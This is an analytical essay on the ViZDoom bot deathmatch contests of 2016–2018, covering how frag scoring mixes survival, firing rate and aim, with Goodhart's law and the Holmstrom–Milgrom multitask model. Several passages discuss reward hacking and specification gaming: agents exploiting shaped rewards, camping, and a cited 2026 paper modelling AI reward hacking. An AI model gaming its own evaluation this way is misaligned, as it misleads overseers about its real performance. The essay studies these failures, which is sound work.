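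Dying also had advantages that a delay would have offset. Wu and Tian observed that their bots rarely picked up ammunition, even when they had run out, but this mattered less because players who die return with a new supply. In 2016 they returned immediately, with full health and two seconds of invulnerability. F1 died so often that it may have been invulnerable for about 13% of its playing time, compared with about 7% for Arnold. Teams that knew their bots would lose ten seconds per death might have trained them to look for ammunition.

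Every kill by one bot is a death for another, so total kills should equal total deaths at the hands of other bots. With no delay and constant rates, the nine bots of 2017 would have made about 3,860 kills but suffered about 3,950 such deaths, so the rates can't all have stayed the same. But the mismatch is only about 2%, which is small compared with Arnold2's projected lead of 91 frags over Marvin. This check doesn't test whether Marvin could still have found enough armour, which is the more serious doubt.

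Ranking bots by frags per live minute would not turn the contest into a test of aim either, because that measure still depends on firing rate. TBoy comes second on it, despite having the lowest shooting precision and the second-lowest estimated precision with a player in view. It scored quickly because it fired 42 rockets a minute.

### Goodhart's law

Marvin's win might look like a case of Goodhart's law, best known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law comes from a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

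*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that relying on a measure can go wrong: the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants of the law.

Regressional Goodhart happens because selecting the highest scores also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, including luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In Track 1, if we estimate chance variation from the numbers of kills and suicides, luck accounts for about a ninth of the variance in frags between the bots. We would then expect Marvin to get about 240 frags in a rerun instead of 248. Arnold2's total would fall by nearly as much, so we can't use this correction to judge which bot was better.

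Luck therefore explains little of the difference between frags and aim. Most of the difference comes from what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the score depends on the goal and on something else its user has overlooked. If we treat frags as a measure of aim, the overlooked causes are live time, firing rate and suicides.

Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases breaks down for extreme ones. The eight bots other than Marvin were alive for between 45 and 54.5 minutes, so ignoring survival time would cause only a small error in estimating how fast each of them scored. Marvin was alive for 64.5 minutes, well outside that range.

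In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, like a teacher who improves students' grades by changing them. A designer of Doom bots might notice that good players pick up many items and reward a bot for every pickup. The bot could then collect items it doesn't need. DoomNet's 873 ammunition pickups look like this mistake, but Wydmuch and colleagues don't report what its makers rewarded.

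Adversarial Goodhart involves people who respond to the measure with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to kill. The deathmatch equivalent would be a team entering a second bot to stand still and be killed by its first. Wydmuch and colleagues report no such case.

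A measure can also stop distinguishing between the best candidates and still be useful for finding them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. They treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and assume that both are normally distributed, so extreme values are very rare. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, then as the threshold on the measure rises, the correlation between the measure and the goal shrinks towards zero among candidates who pass, but their average value on the goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal and the discrepancy are independent and the goal has twice the variance, a candidate who scores 30 points above average on the measure will on average be 20 points above average on the goal.

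In Track 1, frags helped to pick out the bots that landed damaging attacks at the highest rate, but not the most precise bots. The top four made an average of 6.0 damaging attacks per live minute, compared with 4.2 for the other five. Their average shooting precision was 24.4%, slightly below the 25.4% of the others.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a much worse case, strong Goodhart, in which pushing the measure higher drives the goal to its minimum. In their example, very large gaps between the measure and the goal are fairly common and tend to occur when the goal is low. A Doom contest could have had this problem if teams had entered helpers to be killed. The highest totals might then have gone to bots whose only skill was finding their helpers. Armour has a more limited effect, since even a bot that never died would have had only 100 minutes to score.

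### Rewarding one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, covers a related problem, how to reward someone for work that an employer can only partly measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests didn't cover.

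In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, taking into account the pay for it and the personal cost of the effort. Suppose there are two tasks and the employer can measure only the first. If we ignore measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate of pay for the first task is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the first and second tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much more effort on the first task raises the cost of further effort on the second, and C₂₂ is how quickly that cost rises as the worker does more of the second task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The employer should pay what the measured work is worth, minus the value of the work it displaces.

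If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more than B₁. At the other extreme, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a job that is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, where any effort on one task is taken from the other. They prove that the employer should then pay a fixed wage with no bonus, provided that workers are willing to do a certain amount without one.

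In a contest, the organisers are like the employer and the teams are like the workers. Teams have limited time to improve their bots, and the organisers reward only frags. Since the factors in the frag count multiply, a 1% improvement in live time, firing rate or precision adds 1% to a bot's kills. For Arnold2, 1% was about three kills, whether they came from better aim or from three fewer deaths. A team that wants to win should work on whichever factor it can improve with the least effort. On a map known in advance, learning a route past the armour is presumably easier than learning to hit a moving opponent with a slow rocket.

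In 2016, killed bots returned at once, so a team could not increase its bot's live time. Survival helped only indirectly, by denying kills to opponents and letting a bot keep its armour. The 2017 respawn delay rewarded survival directly, so the model predicts that teams would put more effort into it if they had time to adapt to the change.

Ranking by frags gave teams less reason to stop their bots firing at walls. A wasted rocket lowers detection precision but doesn't reduce the frag count unless it kills the bot that fired it. If the organisers wanted bots to recognise when an opponent was present, as their interest in visual learning suggests, frags rewarded this skill only weakly. Eight of the nine bots in Track 1 had a detection precision below 64%, and Arnold2's was only just above that.

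Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a system has limited effort to divide between several qualities and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the system will then put less effort into the qualities left out than its designers would want. They also propose a distortion index, which divides the weight a system effectively gives each quality by the weight its designers would give it.

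This index would be hard to calculate for the Doom contest. The organisers listed the skills they cared about but didn't say how much each should count, so a bot's priorities can't be compared with theirs. Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one quality improves only that quality. In a deathmatch, a bot with better aim kills more of the opponents who would otherwise shoot back, so work on aim also improves survival. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for such overlap and is probably a better guide.

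### A gamed measure or a mixture of skills

A gamed score is a different problem from a mixture, though people often describe both as bad measures. A score has been gamed if it was a reasonable guide to some quality until competitors found a way to raise it without improving that quality. A mixture combines several qualities from the start, so it can mislead a reader who cares about only one of them even if nobody tries to exploit it.

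A bot's frag count depends on its survival, firing rate and precision, even if its makers gave no thought to the scoring rules. A bot could be good at surviving without having been designed for a respawn delay. In 2016, when the contest had no such delay to reward staying alive, Arnold died about half as often as F1.

It is harder to show that anybody gamed the 2017 contest. One way would be to compare how closely frags followed precision before and after the delay, but the organisers recorded no precision figures in 2016. Bell's intentions would also be relevant, but they are unknown. Even if Bell designed Marvin around the delay, gathering was part of the task, so Marvin would have raised its score by getting better at something the organisers wanted.

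Gaming and mixtures need different remedies. Organisers can deal with gaming by closing the loophole, for example by banning teams from entering helpers. They can't remove a mixture that way, since any delay they choose, including none, gives survival some weight. Instead, they can publish the separate factors, as they did in 2017, or decide that the mixture is what they want to measure. Wu and Tian took the second view when they wrote that "An AI is stronger if its frags is ranked higher against others". By that definition Marvin was the strongest bot in Track 1, subject to luck, and its aim mattered only because it helped to produce frags.

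## Rule changes as natural experiments: the Doom contests of 2016, 2017 and 2018

In a natural experiment, a researcher compares results before and after a change they did not control. The Doom organisers changed several rules between 2016 and 2018 but always ranked bots by frags, and they entered some old bots in later contests. The table compares each winner with the bot that had the highest F/D ratio. The totals come from Wydmuch and colleagues for 2016 and 2017 and from ViZDoom for 2018.

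| Contest | Most frags | Highest F/D ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Track 1 | F1 (559) | Arnold (1.90) |
| 2016, Track 2 | IntelAct (256) | Arnold (32.8) |
| 2017, Track 1 | Marvin (248) | Marvin (1.16) |
| 2017, Track 2 | Arnold4 (275) | YanShi (1.47) |
| 2018, deathmatch | Marv2in (342) | unknown, no deaths published |

Marvin is the only winner known to have led on both measures.

### Arnold's two second places in 2016

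F1 won Track 1 in 2016 with 597 kills and 413 deaths, while Arnold came second with 532 kills and 217 deaths. IntelAct, a bot by Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun of Intel Labs, won Track 2 with 256 frags and 83 deaths. Arnold was second again with 164 frags, but died only five times in two hours of play. If the organisers had ranked bots by frags per death, Arnold would have won both tracks.

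Three of Arnold's five deaths in Track 2 were suicides, so its six opponents killed it only twice. A ratio based on so few deaths is unstable. Five more deaths would have halved Arnold's F/D ratio to 16.4, still more than five times IntelAct's 3.08.

IntelAct's lead in frags depended heavily on one map. Track 2 had three maps with four matches on each, and ViZDoom published the frags for every match. IntelAct led by 19 frags after the first map. Arnold won the second by 36 frags to 32, despite making fewer kills, because IntelAct killed itself 17 times. On the third map IntelAct scored 130 frags to Arnold's 53, a difference of 77 that made up most of its final lead of 92.

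Accidents affected the order as well. Clyde came close behind Arnold in Track 1 despite 83 suicides. Engadget's *Facebook and Intel reign supreme in 'Doom' AI deathmatch* (2016) reports that the power supply in the computer of Clyde's maker, Dino Ratcliffe, blew up a day before the deadline, when Clyde had done only about 40% of its planned training. Ratcliffe blamed the suicides on the unfinished training.

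### Crouching

Arnold was hard to kill because it crouched all the time. Poznan University of Technology's *VDAIC 2016 @ CIG* (2016) allowed bots to use any button. Arnold's makers had programmed it to crouch, so the agent had not learned the behaviour itself.

Crouching worked because no bot in 2016 could aim up or down. Huang, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Combo-Action*, say the makers of Arnold, F1 and IntelAct left out vertical aiming to reduce the number of actions their agents had to learn. Shots fired level at standing height could therefore pass over a crouching player. Wydmuch and colleagues add that the other bots had probably never encountered a crouching player in training, so they had not learned how to react.

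Crouching protected Arnold less well against explosions. Opponents killed it 98 times in Track 1, where everyone used rockets in tight spaces and a missed shot would often have exploded on a nearby wall. They killed it only twice in Track 2, where the maps were more open and bots used rocket launchers less. Crouching also didn't help against Arnold's own rockets. Arnold killed itself 119 times in Track 1, more often than its opponents did.

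Crouching raised Arnold's F/D ratio but probably lowered its frag count. Its makers, Chaplot and Lample (2017), thought so because Arnold moved much more slowly while crouched, which made it harder to follow enemies and aim at them. Marvin's armour had no such drawback, since a player in armour can run and shoot as usual.

Chaplot and Lample, who had trained Arnold with its K/D ratio in mind, suggest that it would have been the better bot in a one-on-one deathmatch. This is plausible for Track 2, because a bot in a duel can score only by killing its opponent, and six bots together killed Arnold only twice. IntelAct also killed itself 41 times, so it might have finished a duel with a negative frag count. But it would have had no easier targets to distract it from Arnold. The contest included no duels to test the prediction.

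Ranking bots by kills or frags per death would have created a different problem, because a bot can get a high ratio by camping, which means staying in one area and waiting for enemies. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents did this when they trained a single network for the whole deathmatch. They gave Arnold separate networks for exploring and fighting partly to reduce camping. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021), a later account of the same work, uses the K/D ratio as its main score but also reports kills, to check that the agent explores the map to find enemies.

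### The new rules of 2017

For 2017 the organisers banned crouching, made killed bots wait ten seconds to return and added an elimination round.

Wydmuch and colleagues justify the ban by saying that crouching gave an "enormous advantage" over players who stood, yet a team could get it by programming a single key press. They would have considered it an achievement for an agent to learn to crouch effectively. Other handwritten behaviour remained legal, including IntelAct's choice of weapons and F1's faster movement when it wasn't firing. The organisers seem to have objected to the size of the advantage compared with the skill it required.

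Arnold crouched and still lost both tracks on frags, so the ban was not needed to stop crouching from winning. Crouching mainly improved a statistic that the contest did not use for ranking. It might also have become less effective without a ban, since Marvin and YanShi could aim up and down in 2017.

The organisers introduced the respawn delay to encourage bots to survive and to limit the frags that strong bots could get from weak ones. In 2016, when there was no delay, F1 could win despite dying every 16 seconds on average.

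The results give little support to the second reason. In Track 1, opponents killed each of the bots in fifth, sixth and seventh place about 39 times per match, but they killed third-placed Clyde just as often. They killed the two worst bots less often, WallDestroyerXxx about 22 times per match and Ivomi only about 14, because Ivomi usually killed itself first. When the organisers left both out of the last three matches, the leaders' averages fell only slightly, F1's from 52 frags per match to 48 and Arnold's from 38 to 36.

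The delay did not lead to longer lives either. In Track 1, the seven bots that played 11 matches each in 2016 lived an average of 14.6 seconds per life. The nine bots of 2017 lived 11.5 seconds, not counting the waits, even though fewer opponents were alive at any moment. Suicides rose slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9 per minute alive. The bots may have valued survival more but faced better opponents, or most teams may not have changed their training in response to the rule.

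Most teams skipped the optional warm-up rounds in 2016, so the organisers did not know how many bots to expect or how good they would be. To avoid this in 2017, the organisers added an elimination round, and only teams that had shown a competent bot could enter the final. Track 1 totals ranged from 109 to 248 frags that year, compared with −578 to 559 in 2016.

### F1 and Arnold before and after

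F1 is the most direct comparison between the two years, because the organisers entered it again in 2017 and the rules specify the same map file for Track 1. Its total fell from 559 frags in 11 matches to 164 in 10, or from 51 per match to 16. The delay alone would have reduced the average to about 31 at F1's 2016 rates, so the rest of the fall must have other causes, such as stronger opponents.

Comparing F1 with Arnold also gives a rough idea of the effect of crouching. Arnold2, the 2017 version of Arnold, could no longer crouch, so if the ban mattered, Arnold's results should have changed in ways that F1's did not. The rates below are calculated from the published totals and count all 110 minutes that each bot played in 2016 as live time.

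| Per live minute, Track 1 | F1, 2016 | F1, 2017 | Arnold, 2016 | Arnold2, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Deaths at opponents' hands | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 4.3 |

Opponents killed F1 about one and a half times as fast as before, but they killed Arnold nearly five times as fast. F1's kill rate fell by about a third, while Arnold's rose by about a quarter. Both changes fit the view that crouching had made Arnold safer but less deadly.

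However, Arnold had changed in other ways too. Arnold2 could strafe (move sideways while still facing an enemy), and it no longer had a separate navigation network. Wydmuch and colleagues think that strafing and the loss of crouching might both explain its progress. Strafing may therefore account for some of the extra kills, but it should reduce deaths, so it can't explain why Arnold2 died so much more often.

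F1 is also an imperfect control. The organisers gave all the teams the winning 2016 bots for training, and Axon practised against F1. Some of the 2017 bots may have learned F1's weaknesses, which would make its decline larger than general improvement alone would have caused.

### Track 2 in 2017

The 2017 contest had a second track with the same delay and crouching ban but different maps and weapons. The organisers chose five maps at random from packs made by Doom players and used each for two matches. These maps had far fewer health packs and suits of armour than the map in Track 1, so the results give some evidence of how Marvin did with fewer of them.

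Marvin picked up 30 of these items in Track 2, compared with 626 in Track 1, and came fourth with 193 frags. Wydmuch and colleagues suggest that the scarcity may have contributed to its lower place. In Track 1 Marvin took about six hits per life, while the others took about two. In Track 2 it took 9.4, slightly fewer than Arnold4's 10.0 and YanShi's 10.7. Marvin no longer survived more hits than its rivals, as we would expect if armour had given it that advantage in Track 1.

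Marvin fell to fourth because it scored too slowly, at 2.9 frags per live minute to Arnold4's 4.3, not because it died too often. It died 195 times, fewer than any bot except YanShi. To match Arnold4's total at its own scoring rate, Marvin would have had to cut its deaths to about 23. This overstates the required reduction a little, because armour would also have prevented some of Marvin's 23 suicides and denied its rivals some kills. Even so, a shortage of armour is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

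The results for individual maps don't settle the matter. On the two maps where Marvin found no health packs or armour, it came fourth both times. On the other three it found between 9 and 11 items and came fifth, third and sixth. Finding a few more items made no obvious difference. But Marvin had picked up about 125 in the same amount of time in Track 1, so none of these maps had enough items to test its earlier style of play.

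Accuracy seems to have mattered more in Track 2. The rank correlation between shooting precision and frags was 0.93 for its seven bots, compared with 0.15 for the nine in Track 1. With seven bots, a correlation of 0.79 is statistically significant. Aim may matter more when nobody can collect much armour, but the weaker bots, such as DoomNet, could also have played badly in every respect on unfamiliar maps. Bots could also pick up different weapons, so precision partly reflected which ones they used.

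The contest for first place was as close as in Track 1. Arnold4 and YanShi made 275 kills each, but YanShi killed itself twice and lost by 275 frags to 273. YanShi died less often, 186 times to Arnold4's 220, and led by 42 frags after winning the first three of the five maps. Arnold4 then won the fourth by 84 frags to 56 and the fifth by 57 to 41. By the same calculation as for Track 1, a delay of 12 seconds instead of 10 would have put YanShi narrowly ahead.

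The more accurate of the two leading bots won here, whereas the less accurate one won in Track 1. The leads were two and three frags, too small for either result to be good evidence that accuracy matters more than survival or the reverse.

### Marv2in in 2018

In 2018 the organisers replaced the rocket-only deathmatch with a single-player task, as an entrant explained in the mailing-list thread *question about the contest* (Dun, 2018). Only the deathmatch on unknown maps continued. AIcrowd kept the ban on crouching and required each bot to win a match against Doom's built-in bots before competing. Its rules include nothing about the respawn delay.

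Thirty-three teams submitted 152 agents. The organisers took the three best for the final and added Arnold4, YanShi and IntelAct from earlier years. They rejected one bot because it came from the same code repository as another team's, and each group was allowed only one entry. That limit also makes it harder for a team to enter a second bot that lets the first one kill it.

Ben Bell's Marv2in, the successor to Marvin, won with 342 frags on ten unknown maps. AWM, by a team from Tsinghua University and Tencent AI Lab, was second with 246. Marv2in had the highest score on six of the maps, but its lead over AWM ranged from 29 frags on the last map to −18 on the fifth. Because of this variation, the total lead of 96 frags has a standard error of about 49. Marv2in would therefore probably beat AWM on another ten maps, but this is less certain than one might expect from the size of its lead.

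Marv2in may have won because it collected armour as Marvin did in Track 1, or because Bell fixed the slow scoring that held Marvin back in Track 2. Nobody has published how much armour it collected, how often it died or how well it aimed, so its win does not show that gathering works on unknown maps. In August 2018 Wydmuch promised detailed statistics within the week, but the results page still lists only frags (*CIG 2018 Competition Results*, Wydmuch 2018).

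### The same bot over three years

IntelAct competed in this kind of deathmatch in 2016, 2017 and 2018, and its totals were 256, 221 and 95 frags. The table gives context for these totals, which on their own might look like a small decline followed by a large one.

| Year | Matches or maps | IntelAct's frags | Frags per match or map | Average total of all bots | IntelAct's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
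| 2016 | 12 matches | 256 | 21.3 | 70 | 1st of 7 |
| 2017 | 10 matches | 221 | 22.1 | 190 | 3rd of 7 |
| 2018 | 10 maps | 95 | 9.5 | 194 | 6th of 6 |

IntelAct won in 2016 and scored slightly more per match in 2017, even though it now lost ten seconds to every death. But the other bots had improved much more, and IntelAct went from nearly four times the average score to only 17% above it. Opponents and its own weapons killed it about six times as often per minute alive as in 2016. The 2017 maps were much smaller, so bots met more often and IntelAct had more chances to kill and to die.

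Arnold4 and YanShi also fell in 2018, from 275 frags to 128 and from 273 to 117. Like IntelAct, they lost between 53% and 57% of their totals, and the three bots finished in the same order as before. The three newer bots had probably taken frags that the older ones used to get. Shorter matches could also have caused the fall, but they should have lowered the average for the whole field too, and it rose slightly.

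A frag total is therefore a poor measure of progress from one year to the next. The ranking of bots within the same matches is more informative, and the ranking of these three stayed the same when the maps and opponents changed. It may still change under different rules. F1 beat Arnold by 146 frags in 2016 and lost to Arnold2 by 81 in 2017, after a delay, a ban on crouching, stronger opponents and changes to Arnold.

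Researchers could separate these causes by rerunning the matches and changing one thing at a time. Wydmuch and colleagues link to the entries from both years, packaged with the software needed to run them. The 2016 bots could play on the same map with a ten-second delay, and then without the delay but with crouching disabled. The second test would be slightly unfair to Arnold, which learned to aim while crouching, so its makers would need to retrain it to aim standing up.

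## Training experiments: what agents learn when items, health and kills are rewarded

Match records can't show whether armour caused Marvin's win, because nobody varied how much armour it collected. In a training experiment, researchers can change what an agent is rewarded for and see how its behaviour and score change. Few Doom studies have done this cleanly, but several report both the rewards they used and the items their agents collected, and one changed an agent's priorities without retraining it.

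### Why frags alone are too rare

An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. To earn a frag in the rocket-only track, it has to find an opponent, aim and hit it with a slow projectile. Lample and Chaplot explain that random play produces so few kills that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. A kill also comes some time after the actions that led to it, so the agent can't easily learn which actions helped. When Wu and Tian applied F1's learning method directly to the Track 1 map with eight built-in bots as opponents, the agent didn't learn to play sensibly.

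Designers usually deal with this by reward shaping, adding small rewards for actions that should help the agent reach its real goal, such as picking up ammunition or moving around the map. They may also make the task easier at first. F1, for example, began on a flat map with a few pillars, against pistol-carrying opponents that had 40 health points and moved at a fifth of normal speed.

An agent can also learn to earn the small rewards for their own sake. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (Huang, 2025), a Doom agent gains 0.02 for each health point it picks up and loses 0.01 for each point it loses. An agent that loses 25 points and then recovers them with a medikit gains a net 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a frag. *Playing Doom with SLAM-Augmented Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids this by weighting health gains and losses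 equally, so getting hurt and healing again earns nothing. The stated reason for the equal weighting was to stop the agent from protecting its health at the expense of killing.

### The rewards behind Arnold, Clyde and F1

The top three bots in Track 1 in 2016 all used shaped rewards. Ratcliffe, Devlin and colleagues (2017) report Clyde's rewards in *Clyde*. Lample and Chaplot list Arnold's rewards but don't give their sizes.

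| Event | Arnold (fighting network) | Clyde | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | reward | +10 | +1 |
| Suicide | penalty | −10 | −1, as for any death |
| Death at an opponent's hands | none listed | none | −1 |
| Health pickup | reward | +1 | +0.04 per unit |
| Armour pickup | none listed | +1 | none |
| Ammunition pickup | reward | +1 | +0.15 per unit |
| Losing health | penalty | none | −0.05 per unit |
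| Shooting or losing ammunition | penalty | none | −0.04 per unit |
| Moving | none | none | small reward, with a penalty for staying put |
| Staying alive | none | none | −0.008 per action |

Arnold's separate navigation network earned rewards for picking up items and covering distance, and a penalty for walking on lava.

Clyde and F1 were both rewarded for kills and penalized for suicides, as in the frag count, with each frag worth ten points to Clyde and one to F1. F1 also lost a point when an opponent killed it, although the contest did not directly penalize such deaths. Wu and Tian added a penalty for staying alive to make F1 look for enemies, which added up to the value of a kill after 125 actions, or roughly 11 to 14 seconds of play. This penalty may help explain why F1 killed and died more often than Arnold in 2016, though Arnold's crouching also explains much of the difference.

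Rewarding a behaviour didn't guarantee that a bot would learn it. F1 got an extra reward for collecting ammunition when it was nearly out, but it seldom did so. Clyde got as much reward for ten items as for a kill, but Ratcliffe and colleagues saw it shoot as often as possible, regardless of its ammunition, and do little to stay alive beyond avoiding suicide. They thought it had settled on a simple strategy too early in training. When they added a penalty for shooting, it learned never to fire. Lample and Chaplot had the same trouble with an early version of Arnold, which kept firing at nothing when the ammunition penalty was small and stopped firing altogether when it was large.

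Clyde is the only one of the three with a listed reward for armour, but the contest didn't record pickups in 2016, so we don't know whether the reward worked.

### Arnold and the K/D ratio

Chaplot and Lample write that they trained Arnold to optimise its K/D ratio, although the contest ranked bots by frags. None of the rewards they describe is a ratio, and reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time. The K/D ratio probably influenced Arnold mainly through its makers' choices. They used it to compare versions of the agent, and report that training the network to detect enemies raised the agent's best ratio from below 2 to above 4. A team that chooses between versions this way will tend to keep changes that prevent deaths, even if the agent gets somewhat fewer kills.

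One of their experiments shows how the choice of statistic could matter. They tested Arnold with and without the navigation network for 15 minutes against built-in bots, on a known map with only rocket launchers. The frags in the last row are calculated from their figures.

| | Without navigation network | With navigation network |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 14 | 46 |
| Kills | 167 | 138 |
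| Suicides | 15 | 10 |
| Deaths | 36 | 25 |
| K/D ratio | 4.64 | 5.52 |
| Frags | 152 | 128 |

With the navigation network, Arnold collected three times as many items, died less and had a better K/D ratio, but scored 24 fewer frags. Lample and Chaplot attribute the drop in deaths to regular healing. They add that the map was small and crowded, so the bot didn't need to navigate well to find opponents. Fetching items presumably took time it could have spent fighting.

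The difference in frags is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat kills and suicides as independent events, so it could be luck. If killed players returned immediately in this test, as they did in the 2016 contest, the ten-second respawn delay in the 2017 rules would also have reduced the gap to about 8 frags at the same rates.

On three unfamiliar test maps, where Arnold started with a pistol and could find better weapons, the navigation network raised both its average frag count, from about 32 to 42, and its average K/D ratio, from 3.12 to 6.94. Gathering items may therefore be worth more when they include weapons. However, the navigation network also changed how Arnold explored, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the items.

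### Direct Future Prediction

IntelAct, which won Track 2 in 2016, used a different method, Direct Future Prediction. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) trained a network to forecast several quantities separately and decided afterwards how much each one mattered. The quantities in their main experiments were health, ammunition and frags.

During training, the agent plays and records what it sees, what it does and how its health, ammunition and frags change afterwards. The network receives the screen image, the current values of these three quantities and the goal (explained below). For every possible action, it predicts how much each quantity will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps (32 steps is about 3.7 seconds). Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

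To choose an action, the agent multiplies the predicted changes by a goal vector, a list of weights that says how much it should care about each quantity:

score of an action = (ammunition weight × change in ammunition) + (health weight × change in health) + (frag weight × change in frags)

It then takes the action with the highest score. Only the last three time points count towards the score, and the furthest one counts double.

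The usual weights were 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for frags. Because the three quantities have different scales, Dosovitskiy and Koltun first divided ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30. One frag was therefore worth 60 points of health or 15 units of ammunition.

Suppose, using a single time point for simplicity, the network predicts that by shooting at a monster the agent will gain 0.6 frags, lose 15 health and use 1.5 ammunition. Walking to a nearby health pack would bring 24 health. Shooting scores 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.25 and the health pack scores 0.4, so the agent goes for the health pack. If we keep the same predictions but change the weights so that only frags count, shooting scores 0.6 and the health pack scores 0, so the same agent shoots.

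### Changing the goal without retraining

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this in a maze with scattered health packs and ammunition, where monsters attacked the agent. Each episode lasted a minute or until the agent died. They trained one network with the usual weights throughout and others with weights drawn at random for each episode, then gave each network several goals it might not have seen. The table shows the average ammunition, health and frags at the end of an episode for the fixed-goal network and for one trained on random weights between −1 and 1. Health can be negative because a fatal hit can take away more health than the agent has left.

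| Goal during the test | Fixed-goal network: ammunition / health / frags | Random-goal network: ammunition / health / frags |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weights | 83.4 / 97.0 / 33.6 | 49.3 / 94.3 / 28.9 |
| Frags only | 0.3 / −3.7 / 11.5 | 21.8 / 70.9 / 24.6 |
| Gather ammunition and health, avoid kills | 28.6 / −2.0 / 0.0 | 89.4 / 83.6 / 0.0 |
| Health only | 0.7 / 2.7 / 2.6 | 3.0 / 69.6 / 7.9 |
| Use up ammunition | 1.0 / −8.3 / 1.7 | 0.9 / −8.6 / 1.7 |

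The random-goal network could switch between fighting and gathering. With the usual weights, it killed about 29 monsters per episode. When the goal penalised kills, it killed none and finished with plenty of health and ammunition. The fixed-goal network was much less flexible and usually ended up dead or nearly dead under any goal other than the one it was trained on.

The agents also got fewer frags when they pursued only frags. The random-goal network in the table fell from 28.9 to 24.6, and another, trained on weights between 0 and 1, fell from 31.5 to 20.6. The fixed-goal network fell from 33.6 to 11.5, possibly in part because it had never trained with another goal.

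The likely reason is that the network predicted less than four seconds ahead. A health pack collected now might keep the agent alive for another kill half a minute later, but the network couldn't predict that kill. Giving health and ammunition their own weights made up for this. An agent that could plan for the whole minute would need these weights less, since it could predict that staying alive leads to more kills.

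This experiment is better evidence about causes than the contest records, because only the network's goal changed. In this maze, giving weight to health and ammunition increased the number of kills. But the experiment changed both weights together and didn't measure armour. Death also ended the episode, a much heavier penalty than the ten-second wait in the 2017 contest, so survival should have mattered more here than it did for Marvin.

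Dosovitskiy and Koltun also compared networks that predicted health, ammunition and frags with networks that predicted only frags, in a version of the maze with varied wall textures. Predicting all three gave 22.6 frags per episode, against 10.3 for frags alone. They conclude that the richer feedback makes learning easier. It probably does, but an agent that predicts only frags also can't pursue health or ammunition, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of easier learning from the benefit of pursuing those goals.

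### The Gunner study

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Gunner*, compared six learning agents in a Doom deathmatch with rocket launchers and eight enemies. Most of their reward function follows Arnold's, with these values:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Kill | +10 |
| Death | −10 |
| Suicide | −12 |
| Health pack or armour | +0.4 |
| Weapon or ammunition | +0.5 |
| Injury | −0.5 |
| Shot fired | −0.2 |
| Distance moved | +0.00009 |

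An agent would have to collect 25 health packs or suits of armour to earn the same reward as for one kill. The six agents differed in how they processed the screen, remembered earlier events and explored. DQN (deep Q-network) was the simplest. DRQN added a memory of earlier frames, and the Transformer agent used a different kind of memory. Rainbow combined several improvements to DQN. Gunner combined a deeper vision network, a memory and "noisy networks", which add adjustable randomness to help an agent explore. Gunner (ResNet) left out the noisy networks.

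Each agent played five matches of 900 seconds. Sun and Zhang report these averages:

| Agent | Kills | Deaths | Suicides | Items | Frags | K/D ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner | 345 | 119 | 33 | 134 | 312 | 2.90 |
| Gunner (ResNet) | 325 | 129 | 31 | 87 | 294 | 2.52 |
| Rainbow | 310 | 126 | 26 | 128 | 284 | 2.46 |
| DRQN | 274 | 130 | 20 | 73 | 254 | 2.11 |
| Transformer | 261 | 126 | 24 | 81 | 237 | 2.07 |
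| DQN | 114 | 98 | 23 | 30 | 91 | 1.16 |

In these tests, which Sun and Zhang describe as head-to-head, the agents can't have played only each other. Together they made 1,629 kills and died 728 times, so most of their victims must have been other players, presumably built-in bots. The scores therefore measure how well each agent did against weak opponents and can't be compared with Marvin's.

DQN died least but scored by far the fewest frags. Sun and Zhang attribute both to its habit of staying in a small area, and compare it to players who hide in the battle-royale game *PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds*. Staying put also brought little reward. If only kills (+10) and deaths (−10) are counted, DQN earned about 160 per match and Gunner about 2,260. Nor was it very safe, since DQN still died about once every nine seconds.

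DQN was also worse at shooting. In a separate test where agents stood in the middle of an arena and could only turn and fire, its best average was 27.6 kills per round, against 43.1 for DRQN. Inactivity therefore explains only part of DQN's low deathmatch score. Marvin, by contrast, survived while firing more rockets than seven of its eight rivals.

The agents that collected more items generally scored more frags. The rank correlation is 0.89, which is just high enough to be statistically significant with six agents. Without DQN, it falls to 0.8, which is not significant with five agents.

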